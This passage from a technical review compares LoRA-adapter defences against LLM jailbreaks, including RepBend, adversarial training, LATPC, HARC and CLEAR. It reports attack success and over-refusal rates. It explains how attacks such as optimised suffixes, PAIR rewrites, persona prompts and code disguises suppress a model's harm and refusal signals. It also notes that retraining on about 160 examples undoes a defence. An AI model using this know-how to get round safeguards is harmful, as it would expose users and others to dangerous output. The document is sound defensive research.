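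RepBend cut the average ASR to 3.13% on Llama 3 8B and 3.24% on Mistral 7B, lower than either version of the circuit breaker. On Llama, almost all of its advantage over the retrained circuit breaker came from one attack, which optimises the vectors fed into the model and so requires access to the model's internals. That attack succeeded 3.33% of the time against RepBend and 41.67% against the circuit breaker. On the five attacks that need no such access, the two defences performed almost equally, with an ASR of 3.00% for RepBend and 2.90% for the circuit breaker. On Mistral, RepBend also did much better on those five, with 3.53% against the circuit breaker's 13.87%.

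RepBend had modest side effects on these two models. It lowered average capability by 1.2 points on Llama and 1.5 on Mistral. It left 10.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts unanswered on Llama, the same as the retrained circuit breaker, and 6.4% on Mistral, where the retrained circuit breaker left 2.4% unanswered.

Over-refusal varied more on other models. Yousefpour and colleagues kept the layers and loss weights fixed and tuned only the learning rate and the number of steps. The share of harmless prompts left unanswered rose from 1.2% to 17.2% on Gemma 2 2B, but only from 0% to 0.4% on Qwen2.5 14B. Chua and colleagues' RepBend version of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B refused every harmless prompt in two over-refusal tests.

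## Adversarial training through a LoRA adapter

Adversarial training extends refusal training by searching, before each update, for a small perturbation that makes the model less likely to refuse a harmful request. The update then changes the adapter so that the model refuses despite the perturbation. Models trained this way resist most attacks that resemble the perturbations used in training. They often do worse against other kinds of attack, and the most resistant models tend to refuse many harmless prompts.

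### Two nested steps

A single objective covers both steps:

min_θ { E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} −log p_θ(y | x + δ) ] + c × U(θ) }

- θ is the adapter's trained numbers.
- x is a harmful request and y is a safe reply to it. E is the average over all such pairs.
- δ is the disturbance, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size allowed.
- p_θ is the probability that the model gives the reply with the adapter on.
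- U is the loss on ordinary instructions, which protects capability, and c is its weight.

The inner step (max) picks the disturbance that makes the refusal least likely, and the outer step (min) adjusts the adapter to make the refusal likely again. When ε is zero, the first term is the loss from plain refusal training. The disturbance needs the limit ε because a large enough one could turn a request for a weapon into a request for a recipe, and the model would then learn to refuse recipes.

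The inner step usually raises the probability of a particular harmful reply instead of lowering the probability of the refusal, because a model can fail to refuse in ways that are useless to an attacker, such as producing nonsense.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its hidden state has a positive component along one "refusal direction", and for some harmful request that component is 2. With ε = 2.5, the worst disturbance points opposite to this direction and lowers the component to −0.5, so the model complies. A random disturbance of the same size, in 4,096 dimensions, would typically change the component by only about 2.5/√4,096 ≈ 0.04, so training with random noise would almost never expose the weakness.

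The worst disturbance changes as the adapter changes, so the program has to keep searching for it. *MixAT* (2025), which combines several kinds of disturbance, tested preparing them all in advance on the base model. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5%.

### Disturbing the text or the vectors

Real attackers usually control only the text, so the most realistic disturbance is a rewritten request or a string of extra tokens. Searching for the best string is slow because a token can't change by a small amount, so the program has to swap whole tokens and test many candidates on the model.

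A model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before its first layer. The search takes much less computation when δ is added to the embeddings, or to hidden states in later layers, because the program can calculate how a tiny change to each number in these vectors would affect the reply. A few steps in the best direction then produce a strong disturbance.

However, the disturbed vectors generally don't correspond to any text, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against real prompts. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a simplified model. They prove an upper limit on the model's error when an attacker changes the input, and show that this limit falls as ε in the embedding space rises. The relationship holds for a given embedding matrix,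 but training with a different ε could also change that matrix.

They also trained real models this way, with LoRA on the embedding layer and on the query and key matrices, which set how much weight each token gives to the others. On Mistral 7B, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 74.6% to 7.4% for optimised suffixes, and from 56.0% to 12.2% for PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a request. But the model's ordinary replies got much worse. A judge preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model 91% of the time before training and 16% after. On Qwen2.5 7B, this rate fell only from 91% to 77%. Some of the loss may be due to over-refusal, which Fu and Wang didn't measure separately.

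### Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration

LATPC is a defence that disturbs hidden states during training and then corrects for over-refusal when the model is in use. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, which first appeared in January 2025 and which they later revised. They had observed that jailbreaks make the hidden states of harmful requests look more like those of harmless ones, so they imitate this shift directly:

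1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and record the hidden state of each request's last token.
2. Pair the requests and subtract each harmless state from its harmful partner. The average difference, D, is the "refusal feature" for that layer.
3. Keep the 30% of D's numbers that vary least from pair to pair, and set the rest to zero.
4. While the model reads a harmful training request, subtract 0.6 times the result from its hidden state.
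5. Update the adapter to make a refusal more likely, and train on ordinary conversations as well.

For example, suppose D is (2, −1, 0.5) and its second number varies too much to keep. A hidden state of (5, 1, 2) then becomes (3.8, 1, 1.7).

LATPC replaces the inner search with this fixed recipe, so the disturbance may not be the worst one of its size. The recipe may also keep some numbers that have nothing to do with refusal, because a number that is always close to zero varies very little and can therefore pass the third step.

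The LoRA adapter has rank 64 and covers only layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and layers 8, 16 and 24 in Gemma 7B and Qwen2 7B. The training data included 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests from Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker work. Yi and colleagues added 128 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

#### The calibration step

Adversarial training pushed the hidden states of harmless but suspicious-looking requests towards those of harmful ones. To reverse this, Yi and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to separate suspicious-looking harmless requests from ordinary ones. It computes

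P = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are trained, and the sigmoid function converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If P is above a small threshold P₀, the calibration step moves h just far enough to bring P down to P₀:

h_new = h + [(ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w · h − b) / ‖w‖] × w/‖w‖

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = 0 and h = (2, 1), so w · h = 10 and P is almost 1. With P₀ = 0.01, the logarithm is about −4.6, and the hidden state has to move (−4.6 − 10)/5 = −2.92 units along w. The model then processes the new state, about (0.25, −1.34), as it would an ordinary request.

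Yi and colleagues intend this step to leave harmful requests unchanged, but they trained the classifier on two kinds of harmless request and no harmful ones. The classifier could easily score a harmful request as suspicious-looking too, and the step would then make it look ordinary. The correction also depends on the prompt, so a developer can't fold it into the model's weights.

#### Results

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on HarmBench requests. "Randomised search" is an attack that adds a string found by search to a fixed template. The two baselines above LATPC also disturb hidden states. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes one of them, targeted latent adversarial training. The other, ReFAT, removes the whole refusal feature instead of a selected part.

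| Defence | Plain, ASR (%) | Optimised suffix, ASR (%) | PAIR, ASR (%) | Randomised search, ASR (%) | MMLU | OR-Bench refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 20.8 | 62.4 | 91.8 | 62.6 | 10.0 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 12.6 | 40.3 | 87.4 | 62.9 | 18.6 |
| Targeted latent training | 0.2 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 62.2 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 88.1 | 62.4 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 0.0 | 0.6 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 63.1 | 26.2 |

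LATPC resists these attacks much better than plain refusal training, with no loss on MMLU. Its advantage over the other latent methods is less certain, because Yi and colleagues give conflicting figures for two LATPC results. They report an ASR of 30.8% for randomised search in a comparison of judges, and an over-refusal rate of 36.2% in their test of the calibration step. The over-refusal test has only 130 prompts, and LATPC refused either four fewer of them than ReFAT or nine more, depending on which figure is correct.

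On AdvBench, the average ASR over six conditions was 34.9% for the base model, 24.1% after plain refusal training, 16.8% after targeted latent training and 15.5% with LATPC. The last two results are too close to show which method is better. Randomised search still succeeded 63% of the time against LATPC, compared with 76% against the undefended model. Yi and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a 13% reduction compared with the best baseline, which was a defence based on an optimised safety prompt and had an ASR of 61%.

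The next table shows what calibration added. The ASR is for randomised search on HarmBench requests.

| Model | OR-Bench refused: base → trained → calibrated (%) | ASR: base → trained → calibrated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 → 52.3 → 36.2 | 91.8 → 67.9 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5 → 83.1 → 45.0 | 94.3 → 10.7 → 26.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1 → 48.5 → 33.1 | 24.5 → 0.0 → 0.0 |

Calibration undid some of the over-refusal on all three models, but each still refused at least twice as many of these harmless prompts as its base model did. The test may also make the method look better than it is, because Yi and colleagues took the calibration examples from OR-Bench as well.

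The effects on safety are harder to explain. On Mistral, calibration let more attacks through, as expected from a step that makes requests look ordinary. On Llama, it stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded without it. The Llama result is unexpected because calibration is designed to make a model more willing to answer, and it needs replication.

On Qwen2 7B, LATPC barely raised over-refusal, from 28.5% to 29.7%, but it also gave little protection. PAIR's success rate fell only from 84.2% to 73.6%.

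### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

Longer attack suffixes tend to work better but take longer to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (February 2025) argued in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that a defence can train on much shorter suffixes than it will face. To defend against suffixes of length M, the training length only has to grow in proportion to √M.

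The theorem behind this concerns a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem, each with d features, and it has to predict the answer to a new one. The attacker appends M extra examples and can shift the features of each by a limited amount. If M_train is the number of shifted examples in training and M_test the number in the attack, the error is at most

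O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". Making the attack four times as long multiplies the last term by 16, and doubling the training length divides it by 16 again. This is a claim about growth. It doesn't mean that 11 tokens of training are enough to resist 120 because √120 ≈ 11.

The proof assumes a particular starting point for the weights, unlimited training time, and suffixes that aren't much longer than the original prompt. It also replaces the real training loss with a simpler upper bound.

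Even for this toy model, the result is only a loose upper limit on the error. Before the final simplification, the limit is always more than twice the variance of the correct answers, while a model that always answered zero would have an error of half that variance, whatever the attacker did. So the theorem shows how the guarantee changes with length, but not that the trained model is any good.

Evidence about real language models therefore has to come from experiments. Fu and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the query and key matrices of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each of the 125 updates used eight harmful requests with optimised suffixes and 56 ordinary instructions. They trained with six suffix lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens, and tested with eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens. They tested on 50 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, and counted an attack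 as successful if any of ten replies was harmful.

When training and testing used the same kind of attack, ASR rose with √M_test/M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Many other formulas that increase with M_test and decrease with M_train would also correlate with ASR, so these correlations don't show that the square root is the right form. The 48 results for each model come from only six adapters, so they are weaker evidence than 48 independent results would be.

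A further test on the larger Vicuna 13B is more informative. The table gives the ASR for four of the eight test lengths.

| Suffix length in training | 5-token attack (%) | 20-token attack (%) | 60-token attack (%) | 120-token attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| 5 tokens | 11 | 30 | 55 | 68 |
| 20 tokens | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 |

The adapter trained on 20 tokens had an ASR of 7% against 120-token attacks, while the adapter trained on 5 tokens had an ASR of 30% against 20-token attacks. The plain ratio of attack length to training length is 6 in the first case and 4 in the second, so it wrongly predicts a higher ASR for the first. The square-root formula gives 0.55 and 0.89, which puts the two in the right order. But training on 20 tokens may just produce a stronger adapter, since that adapter's ASR didn't rise with attack length.

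Training on 20-token suffixes was enough, for practical purposes, to resist suffixes six times as long. Fu and colleagues' adapters also resisted suffix attacks better than the published circuit breakers on Mistral 7B, and about as well on Llama 3 8B.

They didn't measure over-refusal, although there was reason to expect some. The safe replies in their training data were four stock refusals, and Kim and Kim found that such replies make a model refuse more harmless prompts.

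### What the training costs

Plain refusal training runs each example through the model once per update, but adversarial training has to find a perturbation first. Fu and colleagues searched for suffixes in 150 rounds of 64 candidates, or 9,600 candidates per attacked prompt. Their training took 12 to 14 hours per model with 20-token suffixes and 18 to 20 hours with 50-token ones. Fu and Wang trained similar models with embedding perturbations in 13 to 17 minutes, though perhaps on different hardware. LATPC avoids the search and needs only the extra passes that record hidden states.

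The *MixAT* team estimated the cost of several methods on Zephyr 7B, an open model based on Mistral.

| Disturbance in training | Graphics processors | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (R2D2, from Mazeika and colleagues) | 8 A100 | 16 h | $192 |
| Embeddings | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | $20 |
| Hidden states | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | $8 |
| Persuasive rewrites | 2 A100 | 2 h 50 min | $9 |
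| Rewrites plus embeddings (MixAT) | 2 A100 | 4 h | $11 |
| MixAT with some optimised suffixes | 1 H200 | 16 h | $80 |

Training on text is expensive only when the program has to search for the text. A language model writes the persuasive rewrites by following ready-made strategies, which costs less than a dollar per run. Training on them is close to plain refusal training on jailbreaks, so comparing the fourth and fifth rows shows roughly what an embedding search adds. With the same number of steps, the run with the search took about 40% longer.

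### Where resistance doesn't carry over

An adapter can protect a model almost completely against one kind of attack and still leave it vulnerable to another. *MixAT* tested these Zephyr models on 40 HarmBench requests. The "any attack" column gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one test, including the plain request.

| Disturbance in training | Persuasive rewrites, ASR (%) | Optimised suffix, ASR (%) | Any attack (%) | XSTest safe, not answered (%) |
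|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 1.2 |
| Optimised suffixes | 65.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Embeddings | 40.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Persuasive rewrites | 2.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 6.0 |
| Rewrites plus embeddings | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 26.0 |

The model trained on suffixes stopped every suffix attack but gave harmful answers to 65% of the persuasive rewrites. The model trained on rewrites had nearly the opposite weakness. With 40 requests, each successful attack adds 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

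Fu and colleagues found a similar limit on Vicuna 7B, where training on suffixes cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to between 42% and 55%, and longer suffixes brought no consistent improvement. Yet the same training, with suffixes of 20 tokens or more, completely stopped an attack that hides the request in a fictional scenario. This may be because that attack uses one fixed role-play template, whereas PAIR keeps rewriting the request.

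Combining disturbances gives broader protection, as the last row of the table shows, but over-refusal can still be severe. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT left 60% of XSTest's safe prompts unanswered, compared with 2% for the base model, while the model's MMLU score fell by less than two points. Weakening the adapter after training may help. *MixAT* reports that multiplying the Zephyr adapter's contribution by a factor between 0.5 and 1 gave good protection with little loss of utility, while factors above 1 led to much more over-refusal.

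## HARC: an adapter that ties recognition of harm to refusal

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) starts from measurements of what jailbreaks do to a model's hidden states, rather than from a search for the model's weak points as in adversarial training. Chua and colleagues, from Microsoft and two Chinese universities, published it in July 2026. They found that a model has one signal for harmful requests and another for refusing, and that a jailbreak can suppress either. They trained a LoRA adapter to produce both signals on every harmful request. The adapter greatly weakened three of the four attacks they tried, with little loss of capability. It was less effective against requests disguised as code, and it raised over-refusal on the two largest models.

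### Two directions in the hidden states

Each signal is a direction, which is a vector of length 1 computed as a difference of means:

v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Here m₁ is the average hidden state over a set of harmful prompts, and m₀ is the average over a set of harmless ones. Suppose two harmful prompts have the states (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless ones have (0, −1) and (2, −3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, −2), their difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between v and a new hidden state measures how strongly that state shows the signal.

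HARC derives both the harm direction and the refusal direction from 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. A chat model receives the user's text followed by a few fixed marker tokens that show where the reply should begin. HARC uses the last token of the user's text for the harm direction and the last marker token for the refusal direction.

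The choice of tokens comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examined harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the text, the answered harmful requests had hidden states like those of other harmful requests, but at the last marker their hidden states were like those of other answered requests. The refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the last token of the text and other refused requests at the last marker. Removing the markers also lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on AdvBench requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

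Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states of harmless requests could make Llama 3 8B refuse nearly all of them. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". On Qwen2 7B, adding the harm direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is good evidence that the harm direction affects whether the model classifies a request as harmful, and that the refusal direction mostly affects whether it refuses.

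### What jailbreaks do to the two signals

Tying a model's harm signal to refusal can only help if the signal is still present during a jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues tested this on successful jailbreak prompts by checking whether the hidden states at the end of the user's text were still closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones.

| Model | Optimised suffix (%) | Persuasive rewrite (%) | Jailbreak template (%) |
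|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

The harm signal usually survived suffixes, but persuasive rewrites removed it in a quarter to more than half of cases.

Chua and colleagues found a similar split on Llama 3.1 8B. "Do Anything Now" prompts, which give the model a persona without rules, suppressed the refusal signal but kept the harm signal. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harm signal but kept the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both. The PAIR result doesn't fit the theory well, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present.

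They then averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the replies and computed two more directions. The harm direction for replies is the difference between harmful and harmless replies, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful replies. The harm signal was strong in the model's answers to the persona and PAIR prompts, even where it had been missing from the prompt, but weaker in its answers to CodeAttack.

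Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. A simpler explanation is that hidden states reflect the subject of the text. They will differ between an answer about explosives and one about Roman history whether or not the model represents either as harmful. Zhao and colleagues' question test helps to rule out this explanation for prompts, but Chua and colleagues' measurements don't rule it out for replies.

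### The training objective

The loss has four terms:

L = L_prompt + L_reply + 10 × L_KL + L_refusal

The first two terms act on the directions. For a harmful request, the prompt loss is

L_prompt = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

where p_harm is the cosine between the hidden state and the harm direction at the last token of the text, and p_ref is the same for the refusal direction at the last marker. Once a cosine reaches the margin of 0.5, raising it further gains nothing. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both cosines down to zero. The cosines in this table are made up for illustration.

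| Signals in the prompt | p_harm | p_ref | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Harm only | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Refusal only | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The harm-only request adds 0.4 to the loss because its refusal cosine is too low. The adapter learns to link the two cosines because training raises both on the same requests, although nothing in the formula links them directly.

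L_reply has the same form and uses the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The training data pairs harmful requests with refusals, so this term seems to act on refusals, not on harmful answers.

L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that RepBend also uses. It keeps the adapted model close to the base model on harmless replies. Its weight is ten times that of the other terms because Chua and colleagues think capability is the easiest thing to damage. L_refusal is the ordinary refusal loss.

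HARC applies the direction losses only at certain layers, which it chooses by a score:

score = (1 − |c₁|) × (1 − |c₂|) × |c₃| × |c₄|

- c₁ is the cosine between the harm and refusal directions for prompts, and c₂ is the same for replies.
- c₃ is the cosine between the harm directions for prompts and replies, and c₄ is the same for the refusal directions.

A layer scores highly if harm and refusal are easy to tell apart and each looks similar in prompts and replies. With cosines of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168. If the first cosine, c₁, were 0.9, the score would fall to 0.021. Training starts with the two highest-scoring layers, and the number rises to four over the first 1,000 steps, ending with layers 25 to 28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 21 to 24 on Qwen2.5 7B. The score doesn't measure how much a layer affects behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues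 added directions to Llama 3 8B, two earlier layers, 9 and 11, worked best.

The adapter changes the hidden states, so the original directions gradually become outdated. Every 200 steps, HARC computes new ones from the adapted model, mixes 70% of the old direction with 30% of the new, and rescales the result to length 1. If the old direction is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the mixture is (0.88, 0.24), which is about (0.96, 0.26) after rescaling.

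The adapter has rank 32 and covers the attention and feed-forward matrices. On Llama 3.1 8B it has 84 million trained parameters, about 1% of the model's total. Training takes 4,000 steps with 24 examples each, half of them harmful requests from Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker data. Chua and colleagues have released the adapters for the two smaller models, both as separate files and merged into the full models.

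### Results on four models

Chua and colleagues tested each attack with 100 JailbreakBench prompts. PAP rewrites a request persuasively, and DeepInception sets it inside nested fiction. Each cell shows the reported attack success rate (ASR) before and after training.

| Model | PAIR (%) | PAP (%) | DeepInception (%) | CodeAttack (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 → 6.0 | 65.5 → 1.0 | 24.5 → 1.0 | 35.0 → 29.0 | 43.0 → 9.2 |
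| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.8 → 14.0 | 72.8 → 4.0 | 63.7 → 1.0 | 41.7 → 34.0 | 63.2 → 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.5 → 0.8 | 78.8 → 0.5 | 21.3 → 0.0 | 68.8 → 24.2 | 61.8 → 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.5 → 4.7 | 64.7 → 9.5 | 20.8 → 1.3 | 63.2 → 43.8 | 52.3 → 14.8 |

These figures are probably rescaled average scores rather than shares of successful attacks. The paper's main text describes them as shares, but according to an appendix, GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 and the reported figure is (mean score − 1)/4. The base models' numbers fit the appendix, since no whole number of successes out of 100 gives 65.5%. On this reading, the average score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 2.72 to about 1.37, which is a large improvement but doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

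It is also odd that all eight of HARC's scores on the two smaller models are whole percentages, since the formula allows steps of 0.25 points. Chua and colleagues may have rounded them or scored HARC differently from the base models. HARC's scores on the larger models do use the finer steps, and the reductions are similarly large, so a difference in scoring is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

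All four attacks used fixed prompts from their published sets, so even PAIR couldn't keep rewriting its prompts after the adapted model refused. Some of the test requests may also have helped set the directions, because JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from AdvBench. This probably matters little, since each direction averages over 300 harmful prompts.

The next table shows the costs. Capability is the average of five tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding, following instructions and conversation.

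| Model | XSTest safe, refused (%) | CoCoNot, refused (%) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9 → 3.5 | 7.4 → 8.1 | 66.8 → 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1 → 2.6 | 9.4 → 4.2 | 71.4 → 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 → 6.5 | 2.0 → 7.4 | 79.3 → 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.4 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 14.8 | 79.8 → 78.5 |

HARC reduced over-refusal on XSTest for the smaller models, which is rare for a safety adapter. The rates are consistent with a test on 230 prompts, not the full 250. Assuming 230 prompts, the 95% interval for the drop is 2.7 to 12.4 points on Llama and 2.2 to 11.2 on Qwen, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The small rise on CoCoNot for Llama 3.1 8B is probably a single extra refusal.

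Over-refusal follows a different pattern in the larger models. Chua and colleagues describe it as close to the base models' level, but on CoCoNot it more than tripled for Llama and rose more than fivefold for Qwen. Neither test contains harmless requests written like jailbreaks, which the published Llama circuit breaker often failed to answer. HARC's harmless training examples are ordinary conversations, so it is unclear how HARC would respond to such requests.

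Capability barely changed on average. The largest drop in mathematics was on Llama 3.1 70B, from 93.2% to 89.6%. This is a difference of nine problems out of 250 and could be due to chance.

Chua and colleagues rate HARC's overall balance above that of six alternatives, but an attacker who can retrain the model can undo the defence with about 160 harmful examples.

### Which parts of the training matter

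Chua and colleagues trained versions with some terms switched off to find out what each term contributes. The ASR columns show averages over PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack. "Ordinary fine-tuning" trains on refusals and normal replies without any of the other terms.

| Training | Llama 8B, ASR (%) | Llama 8B, XSTest refused (%) | Qwen 7B, ASR (%) | Qwen 7B, XSTest refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 10.9 | 63.1 | 9.1 |
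| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.0 | 23.9 | 31.2 | 33.9 |
| Refusal loss and divergence | 23.3 | 6.5 | 40.0 | 9.6 |
| The same, plus prompt directions | 12.0 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 5.7 |
| The same, plus reply directions | 11.3 | 7.8 | 21.7 | 10.4 |
| All four terms | 12.0 | 3.5 | 17.3 | 2.6 |

The divergence term accounts for most of the reduction in over-refusal. Adding it to the refusal loss lowered the XSTest rate on Llama from 23.9% to 6.5%, though more attacks succeeded. Adding the direction losses then cut ASR by roughly half or more.

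The case for using both direction losses is weaker. Chua and colleagues argue that the full objective is needed for the best balance because it gives the lowest over-refusal. But on Llama, the model trained with the full objective refused only about one fewer prompt than the model trained with prompt directions alone. On Qwen it refused about seven fewer, a difference that could still be due to chance, and its ASR was slightly higher. The prompt directions alone may give nearly all of the benefit.

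### Why code-disguised requests barely improved

CodeAttack's score on Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Even after training, the hidden states of CodeAttack prompts stayed close to those of harmless requests.

Chua and colleagues explain this by saying that the loss can only amplify an existing signal, because the gradient (the push that training applies to the hidden state) shrinks as the signal does. Their formula doesn't support this, because for a cosine p the gradient has size √(1 − p²)/‖h‖, which is largest when p is zero. If the training data had contained harmful prompts with neither signal, the loss would have produced large gradients for them.

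The training data is a more likely cause. It contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts, so any protection had to carry over from other harmful requests. A persona prompt still produces the harm signal that the adapter has learned to follow with a refusal. The adapter processes a request disguised as code like an ordinary one, and the divergence term trains it not to change the responses to ordinary requests. The 70B model improved more, from 68.8% to 24.2%, perhaps because a more capable model detects more of the harm inside the code.

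Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions. Adding these requests to the training examples would be a more direct remedy. They also tried merging HARC into the model and training a second adapter with direct preference optimisation (DPO). On Llama, this cut CodeAttack's score to 6.0% but raised refusals on CoCoNot from 8.1% to 19.5%. On Qwen, it helped against CodeAttack but weakened the defence against the other three attacks, so the mean score rose from 13.3% to 26.0%.

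### Making successful jailbreaks look like failed ones

A smaller adapter from June 2026 also works on hidden states, but without defining harm or refusal in advance. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared jailbreaks that worked on Llama 3.1 8B with jailbreaks that failed, and trained the model to process the successful ones more like the failed ones.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero:

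z = max(0, Wx + b)

Here x is the hidden state, with 4,096 numbers, and z is the list of 65,536 features. Training also fits a matrix D so that Dz is close to x, and penalises large feature values so that only a few features are active at once. The procedure for the adapter was:

1. Give the model 9,938 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, and have Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score the replies. The model complied with 4,571 of them, or 46%.
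2. Compute the features at layer 19 for the last token of each prompt.
3. Average the features of the failed jailbreaks.
4. Train a rank-4 LoRA adapter on the attention matrices before layer 19, so that the features of successful jailbreaks move towards that average.

The loss is the mean squared difference between a successful jailbreak's features and the average. For a jailbreak with features (4, 0, 2) and an average of (1, 1, 2), the loss would be (9 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 3.3. The training uses no example replies or harmless prompts, but it can still produce refusals because the average comes from prompts that the model was about to refuse.

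Suresh and colleagues argue that successful jailbreaks activate extra features that distract the model. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and failed ones activated 5.3. Selecting features by their correlation with success guarantees some gap, but successful jailbreaks also had more active features overall.

On 1,988 test prompts, compliance fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.09%, and the model refused 3.0% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts with the adapter, compared with 3.5% without it. The adapter has about 2 million trained parameters, roughly a fortieth as many as HARC has on the same model.

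About 90.4% of the jailbreaks that had worked on the base model failed on the adapted model. The rest make up only about 4.4% of the test prompts, so for compliance to be 7%, the adapted model must also have complied with roughly 50 prompts that the base model had refused.

The test prompts were a random 20% of the same WildJailbreak sample, and the other 80% were used for training. The same request can therefore appear in both parts, in different disguises. Suresh and colleagues report no other jailbreak test for the adapter, so the 7% may not predict how well it resists unfamiliar attacks. The figure also can't be compared with HARC's results, which come from different prompts and a different scoring method.

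A second experiment casts some doubt on their explanation. They trained another adapter to make the features of error-filled speech transcripts more like those of clean text. Accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose by 8.9 points, but it also rose by 7.9 points on the clean text, which had no transcription errors. The training must therefore have done more than remove distracting features, and the same may be true of the jailbreak adapter.

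## Adapters whose strength can be varied: CLEAR and constitutional adapters

A LoRA adapter normally makes the same change to a model's weights for every prompt. CLEAR and constitutional adapters multiply that change by a number that can vary while the model is in use. In CLEAR (August 2026), a small network called a gate computes the number from each prompt, while in constitutional adapters (September 2026) the operator of the service sets it. CLEAR almost eliminated harmful answers to HarmBench requests and preserved mathematical ability better than an always-on adapter, but there is little evidence on how well it resists jailbreaks. Constitutional adapters resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than system prompts did, but about two thirds of those attacks still succeeded, and the LoRA version nearly halved the model's coding score.

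### How CLEAR's gate works

Each adapted matrix in *CLEAR* turns its input h into

h′ = (W + gΔW)h

- W is the frozen matrix, and h′ is the output.
- ΔW is the ordinary LoRA change, (α/r)BA, with a rank of 8.
- g is the gate's output, a number between 0 and 1.

When g is 0, the model is identical to the base model. When g is 1, the adapter works like any other LoRA adapter.

The model processes each prompt twice. On the first pass the adapter is off, and CLEAR averages the prompt's hidden states from three middle and later layers. The gate converts this average into g. The model then processes the prompt again with the adapter at strength g, which stays the same for the whole reply. The adapter applies only to the query and value matrices in each layer's attention.

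The gate has two layers. The first reduces the averaged hidden state to an eighth of its length, and the second reduces that to a single number. On Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers, the gate has 2,304 × 288 + 288 + 288 + 1 = 664,129 parameters, the figure *CLEAR* gives. The same design has about 2.1 million parameters on Llama 3 8B.

### Training the gate and the adapter

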